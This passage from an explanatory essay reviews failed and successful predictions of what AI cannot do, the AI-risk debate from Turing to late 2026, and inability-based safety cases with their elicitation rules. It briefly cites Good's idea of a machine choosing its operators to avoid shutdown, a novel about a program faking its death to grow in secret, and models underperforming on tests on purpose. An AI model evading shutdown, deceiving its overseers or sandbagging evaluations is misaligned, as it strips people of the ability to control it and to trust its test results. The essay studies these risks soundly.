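| Effort | No serious attempt to supply world knowledge | Many projects, weak computers | Much less than for chess | Under twenty years | Not needed |
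| Trend | Too short to judge | From 10 words to about 100 in 17 years | Slow improvement | Disappointing progress | Not relevant |
| Known cause | Missing knowledge, no known remedy | Missing knowledge, perhaps slow computers | No good way to score positions | Too many combinations | Each unit receives too little of the picture |
| Equal conditions | Same text for both | No direct comparison | Same board and rules | No direct comparison | People do badly too |
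| Occasional success | Possible by luck | About 95% with small vocabularies | None against strong players in even games | In narrow fields only | On small pictures |
| Rules out too much? | Yes | No | Yes, if based on tree size | No, it allows for programs with expert knowledge | No |
| Refuting result | One sentence, but success might be luck | A working typewriter | A win over a top player | A general solver by 2000 | An error in the proof |
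| Reasonable conclusion | Not soon | Not soon | Not soon, no basis for a century | Probably not by 2000 | A lasting limit of this kind of network |

Most of the critics' cautious claims would have passed these checks, and their sweeping ones would have failed. This is weaker evidence for the checks than it looks, because I chose them knowing how these cases turned out. A better test would be to apply them to current disputes and compare the results with what happens later.

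In several other cases, the checks would have given the wrong answer. Minsky and Papert also guessed that networks with several adjustable layers would lead nowhere. In 1969 that guess would have passed most of the checks because three groups had tried and failed to train such networks, there was little sign of progress, and researchers knew why the problem was hard. Nobody had proved the guess, but most correct predictions of failure are also made without proof.

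The opening calculation shows how the evidence could mislead. Suppose each group had a 50% chance of success if training such networks was possible. If the attempts were independent, three failures would raise the probability of a limit from 30% to 77%. But all three groups used units with a sharp threshold, which later proved to be a large part of the problem. If that shared choice was enough to stop all of them, their failures count as one failed attempt, and the probability rises only to 46%. In 1969, researchers had little reason to single out the threshold.

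Judging by these signs would have led to an even worse mistake about the fast Fourier transform. A fundamentally faster method would have been famous at once, yet nobody found one for 61 years. The effort, the trend and the lack of even occasional success all pointed to a limit, and the only reason for doubt was that nobody had proved one.

Pierce's case shows that an explanation for a failure can be partly right and still mislead. Machines did lack a native speaker's knowledge of language, but useful dictation required far less knowledge than that. The check on scope would have revealed this only if somebody had asked in 1969 how much a machine could do for one cooperative speaker. McCarthy came close to asking that in his draft reply.

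The checks can also lead to too much optimism. In the early 1980s, Lenat's explanation for the brittleness of expert systems was plausible, and nobody had tried his remedy at scale or proved that it would fail. Programs with more rules tended to handle more cases. Someone using the checks would probably have classed hand-written common sense as immature and recommended more work, but Cyc still cannot do what Lenat planned.

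## How have verdicts of "cannot" shaped the debate about AI risk?

When people wrongly conclude that machines cannot do something useful, they lose time and money. If the capability is dangerous, they may also fail to prepare for it. Some of the first people to think seriously about computers feared this.

In a 1951 lecture, Turing predicted that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that we should expect the machines to take control at some stage. *Mocking AI Panic* (2015) quotes him as calling the prospect "remote" but "not astronomically remote". He thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

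Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that a belief about machines' limits was hiding the danger. He observed that most people thought only what someone had put into a machine could come out of it. They inferred that its makers could always step in and change its course, so they "pooh-poohed the dangers".

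Wiener's counterexample was IBM's checkers program, which could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. But he worried mainly about speed, because a machine no cleverer than its owner can still finish a task before the owner understands what it is doing. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one we really want.

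The programmer, Arthur Samuel, replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces his central claims that a machine "does not possess a will" and that its apparent intentions are those of the programmer or "subsidiary intentions derived from these". With the second claim, Samuel concedes most of what Wiener needed, because the bottle factory has no will either, and its intention to keep making bottles comes entirely from its owner's instructions.

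Samuel repeated his case four years later in *Fortune*. According to Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, he thought a machine could do nothing until someone had shown it how, so people would necessarily stay on top. The one exception he allowed was an artificial brain, which he thought about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck added an estimate that copying the brain's 10 billion cells would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. His own figures, with an average of 100 connections per cell, give

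10¹⁰ × $0.05 + 10¹² × $0.01 ≈ $10.5 billion,

about a hundred-millionth of the printed total and less than the United States spent on going to the moon. Samuel's better argument was that nobody knew how to connect the cells.

In 1965 I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described a machine that could far surpass anyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design better ones, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". In a passage reprinted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, he called such a machine the last invention people would need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He found it curious that people seldom made this point outside science fiction.

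*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes Good's 1970 comments on simply switching such a machine off. Good wrote that the machine could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. He proposed an association to study the problem and hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980.

### After the promises failed

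That discussion was far smaller than Good wanted. A common explanation is that AI's failures made the danger look silly, and some direct evidence supports this.

The best contemporary account is Fred Hapgood's 1974 *Atlantic* article, *Computers aren't so smart, after all*. Hapgood looked back on "the great computer craze" of the late 1950s and 1960s and compared its predictions of mass unemployment and computers seizing power with what machines could do by 1974. He had played the chess program Mac Hack at MIT and stopped after about five games because beating it had become too easy. The post office's best address reader cost $800,000 and could handle only 5% of the mail. He also reported that ALPAC had found readable translation to be receding in proportion to the money spent on it, which goes well beyond the committee's actual finding. He thought new programs were unlikely to make the fear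 of machines "taking over" as intense as it had been.

Researchers had also become more cautious about forecasting human-level AI, partly because their early forecasts had failed. Muehlhauser quotes the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who wrote in 1976 that the field had always been "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". Fear of being seen as crackpots could have given researchers a reason not to talk about machines taking over the world, but McDermott did not say that it kept anyone silent.

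The silence was also less complete than people often suppose. Muehlhauser's timeline of new ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe has six entries for 1947 to 1970 and four for 1971 to 1992. The later entries include a 1977 novel about a program that fakes its own death to grow in secret, and the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 argument that intelligent machines threaten our existence but that we have little choice except to build them. The timeline is a poor measure of how much people discussed the subject, because it includes only new ideas and Muehlhauser calls it incomplete (it leaves out Wiener, for example).

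Other causes may explain much of the neglect. Two of the three best-known early writers on the risk died before the disappointments of the 1970s, Turing in 1954 and Wiener in 1964. Nuclear war was a more immediate threat to civilisation. Computers had also begun to raise problems that did not depend on their becoming intelligent. Hapgood himself expected that speech recognition, if it ever worked, would let governments monitor hundreds of thousands of telephone calls at once. The failures, the researchers' new caution and Hapgood's opinion are all on record, but the claim that the failures caused the neglect is a plausible inference.

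### Overpopulation on Mars

Interest in AI risk revived in the 2010s, especially after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Several leading AI researchers replied that it was too early to worry because machines were still so limited.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, made the most famous version of this argument in 2015. He compared worrying about evil AI with worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". He did not rule out either, but he saw no productive way to work on the problem when nobody had yet set foot on Mars.

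In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, published an article in *MIT Technology Review* called *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. He had asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when they expected superintelligence, and 80 replied:

| Answer | Fellows | Share |
|---|---|---|
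| Within 10 years | 0 | 0% |
| In 10 to 25 years | 6 | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 54 | 67.5% |
| Never | 20 | 25% |

Etzioni added the last two groups and concluded that 92.5% of the fellows thought superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". But we could equally add the middle two groups and conclude that 75% expected it to arrive. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out in a reply in the same magazine that the survey had no question about whether superintelligence would be dangerous. To conclude "no threat" from "more than 25 years", we would also have to assume that the necessary preparations take less than 25 years.

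Brooks gave the fullest statement of the argument in 2017. He thought mistaken predictions were causing "fear of things that are not going to happen", and that people made them because they took success at one task as a sign of general competence. "Today's robots and AI systems are incredibly narrow in what they can do," he wrote. A program could label a photograph as people playing Frisbee in a park, but it could not determine whether a three-month-old can play or a person can eat a Frisbee. He also said no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming course.

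Both examples were accurate in 2017 but are now out of date. An ordinary language model can answer all of his Frisbee questions and fix programs much longer than a page. The examples were very weak evidence about what machines would be able to do ten years later.

Brooks also made arguments that do not depend on how limited machines were in 2017. He expected a series of less capable machines to come before any superintelligent one, giving people time to adapt. He also thought that machines would spread slowly through the physical economy, since new factories were still using a type of controller introduced in 1968. Both are reasonable points about speed. He was less convincing when he argued that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the harm it was causing. A program could understand the harm and cause it anyway, as embezzlers do. Wiener worried that a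 machine would have the wrong purpose, and understanding the consequences does not by itself change a purpose.

### Rutherford's moonshine

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, likes to answer confident dismissals with a story from physics, which he includes in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* the next day and thought of the nuclear chain reaction while on a walk in London.

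By Russell's account, Szilard found a way around Rutherford's "cannot" within 24 hours. He imagined an element whose nucleus, when struck by one neutron, would release energy and two more neutrons. Those would split two more nuclei, then four, then eight. After 80 doublings, the reaction would be splitting 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, nuclei, the number in roughly half a kilogram of uranium.

The story is less simple than this. Rutherford was right about the method he was discussing. In 1932 his colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. At 250,000 volts, only about one proton in a billion succeeded. Each success released about 17 million electronvolts (a unit of energy), but the billion protons had used

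10⁹ × 250,000 = 250 trillion electronvolts,

about 15 million times as much. *The Times* reported that Rutherford expected no net gain of energy from these processes. That is the limit of a method, and Szilard escaped it by using neutrons, which have no electric charge and so are not repelled by the nucleus. The historian John Jenkin has also argued that Rutherford privately warned a senior British official that nuclear research might one day matter for defence. If so, his public dismissal did not fully express what he believed.

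The 24-hour figure is also misleading. It comes from Szilard's later recollections, and he had only an idea. He spent years looking unsuccessfully for an element that would work. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in Berlin in December 1938, the first chain reaction followed in December 1942, and the first bomb exploded in 1945. Rutherford's statement would have been right if it had covered only the next five years.

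Fusion power, another example from nuclear physics, gives the opposite lesson. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, the head of India's atomic programme, predicted that people would learn to control it within twenty years. In 1974 Hapgood listed fusion among the promises that seemed "more distant than ever", and there is still no commercial fusion plant. Russell's story doesn't show how often eminent experts are wrong to dismiss something, but it does show that a dismissal can prove badly wrong within a few years, so a dismissal alone doesn't justify ignoring a danger.

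Szilard's experience also bears on Ng's argument that early work is unproductive. In 1933 nobody could have designed safety equipment for a reactor, because nobody knew what its fuel would be. But Szilard still found useful things to do. He assigned his patent to the British Admiralty in 1936 to keep it secret, and in early 1939 he urged other physicists not to publish their results on uranium. Russell thinks the comparison with Mars is also wrong because companies are spending billions to build human-level AI. He likens this to humanity planning a move to Mars without considering what people will breathe there.

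### Waiting for a clear sign

In October 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued against waiting until machines are obviously close to being dangerous, in an essay called *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*.

Yudkowsky began with a 1960s experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had students answer questionnaires while smoke slowly filled the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky inferred that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it lets people leave without looking foolish. He thought no event would do the same for advanced AI, because researchers would always be able to point to something that machines still could not do.

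He added that even the people who achieve a breakthrough can think it is far away. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi thought in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was a remote possibility, about 10%, and three years later he directed the first one.

Yudkowsky also described asking a panel of experts to name the least impressive thing that they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one suggested scoring 80% or more on Winograd schemas, which ask what a pronoun refers to, as in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." The best systems then scored about 60%. The expert was right, but only just. OpenAI's GPT-2 scored about 71% in early 2019, and another system reached 90% later that year. Even specialists evidently find it hard to forecast what AI will be unable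 to do in two years, which should make us doubt confident claims about the next twenty-five years.

Yudkowsky's position that no observation could count as a warning is hard to test, because it implies that a lack of warnings couldn't reassure us either. In 2020 Etzioni offered a more testable alternative, a list of "canaries", or milestones that AI should reach before human-level AI arrived, including driverless cars and AI doctors. People still disagree, as Yudkowsky would have expected, about whether today's driverless taxis and medical language models count.

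### The same history as a reason for calm

Other researchers see the same history as a reason to distrust the alarm, because AI's promoters have repeatedly expected too much too soon and people who fear AI may be making the same mistake. Mitchell's 2021 paper on the cycles of hype attributes the overconfidence to four fallacies. One, which Dreyfus had also criticised, is to treat success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence. Another is to assume that intelligence is all in the brain and can be separated from a body, emotions and common sense. Mitchell thinks that fears of a superintelligence with a foolish goal depend on this assumption.

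Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University made a different case in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compared AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. They expected AI to spread at a similar pace, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also noted that the field's founders thought they were close to the goal when they had barely started, and that today's researchers could be making the same error.

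This argument is stronger than a list of things models cannot do, because a model's next success does not refute it. It depends on institutions being slow and people staying in control. It is less reassuring about a small group that misuses a model, since the group doesn't have to wait for others to adopt the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend preparing for such misuse by strengthening defences elsewhere, such as computer security.

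They later clarified the conditions of their view. In November 2025 they published a joint statement with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI able to do everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They disagreed mainly about whether it would arrive that soon.

### Late 2026

The dispute is now largely about dates. In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that human-level AI was not close because models could not learn on the job as employees do. Patel announced a change of mind on 13 November 2026 in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier that year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every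 field by 2030, largely because it advanced so quickly in mathematics.

Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040. The two forecasts don't directly conflict, because AI could surpass every expert years before it took over every job.

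Patel's inference from mathematics is uncertain, because most research results are harder to check than proofs. Still, Erdil is the more cautious of the two, and a 20% chance within about two years would have seemed extraordinary to the fellows in Etzioni's survey, none of whom expected superintelligence within ten years. Erdil's date of 2040 also falls within the 25 years that Etzioni treated as the foreseeable future. Erdil's estimates don't support Ng's argument that it was too early to start work.

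### Proving that a model cannot

AI companies now use claims of inability to justify releasing models with fewer safeguards. To do this, a developer must show that a model is unable to help with something dangerous, such as making a biological weapon. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues called this an inability argument in *Safety Cases*, and distinguished it from arguments that safeguards would contain a capable model or that the model could be trusted.

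To argue that a model cannot give meaningful help to someone trying to cause serious harm, a developer first works out how a person could use the model to do so, then chooses tasks that the person would need help with. Testers try to get the model to do those tasks as well as it can. If it scores below a level set in advance, with some margin for later improvement, the developer concludes that it can't provide enough help to matter. The argument fails if the developer overlooked a route to the harm, chose tasks that are harder than the real ones, or did not bring out the model's full ability.

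The companies' safety frameworks therefore include rules on elicitation. They revise these documents often, but the main requirements were in place by 2025:

- Anthropic's policy told testers to assume that attackers might bypass a model's safeguards or steal the model. They had to test versions without the safety training that makes models refuse, and to consider what an attacker could gain from tools, further training and expert prompting. They also had to forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of tests.
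- OpenAI's framework aimed to estimate the full capability that a determined adversary could extract.
- Google DeepMind's framework called for tests that would give a warning before a model reached a dangerous level.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, adds that testers should guard against models that underperform on purpose. These rules are much better than any that ALPAC or Lighthill worked under, but the companies still largely decide how much effort is enough.

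AI developers have begun to take precautions when a test leaves a model's abilities unclear. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model could substantially help someone with basic technical training make a biological or similar weapon, but it applied stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule this out. This reverses the burden of proof, since earlier critics had asked for evidence that machines could do something before they would take the possibility seriously.

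### A trial with 153 novices

Most tests of biological risk use written questions, and a good answer on paper may not help a beginner in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The participants attempted real laboratory tasks that together resembled producing a virus from genetic material.

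Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without them (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The difference is far from statistically significant. This result could easily be mistaken for proof that language models cannot help novices with dangerous biology.

With only nine successes, though, the trial could not measure the effect precisely. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of the two success rates, so the result is compatible with models making success almost three times as likely or much less likely. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. On cell culture, for example, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without them, although that difference could also be due to chance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible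 range from 0.7 to 2.6.

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it cannot settle what current models can do. Its results also depended on how well the beginners used the models, and the Oxford trial of medical advice showed how much of a model's knowledge can fail to reach the user. People with more practice using models, or with some laboratory training, might have gained more.

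Anthropic's more recent decisions show how claims about what AI models cannot do have narrowed. By September 2026 it was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which covers known weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance.

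His doubt is reasonable. Experts can list the steps for a known weapon and grade the model on each, but nobody has such a list for a novel one. Testers must instead use related research problems and guess how well those problems represent the real task. They may also lack good examples for training the model.

### Two kinds of mistake

A developer who relies on such a test can make either of two mistakes. It can wrongly decide that the model lacks the ability, or it can raise a false alarm and restrict a harmless model. Suppose p is the chance that the ability is present despite a reassuring test, H is the harm that would then be expected without safeguards, e is the share of it that safeguards would prevent, and C is their cost. Safeguards are worth having if

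p × e × H > C.

For example, if the safeguards cost $50 million and prevent half of an expected harm of $100 billion, they are worth having when p is above 0.1%. No trial of 153 people could bring p below that. When the possible harm is this large, a developer needs far better evidence to remove a safeguard than to keep one.

This reasoning can justify too much, because anyone can assume an H large enough to outweigh any C. False alarms also do damage. A filter that blocks questions about viruses also blocks vaccine developers, and that damage belongs in C even though it never appears in the company's accounts. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then released it that November after finding no strong evidence of any. The delay itself did little harm, but some people have since cited the episode as a reason to dismiss later warnings.

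Hapgood noticed the same effect in 1974. He thought the exaggerated fears of the 1960s had left the public "overprepared" for the next wave of automation, and that people would be indifferent to real achievements.

A company can more easily correct a mistake about what a model can do if it offers the model only through its own servers. It can relax a filter that proves unnecessary or add one when somebody discovers a new danger. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards, so a claim that the model cannot do something dangerous must hold for every method of eliciting its abilities, including methods invented after the tests.
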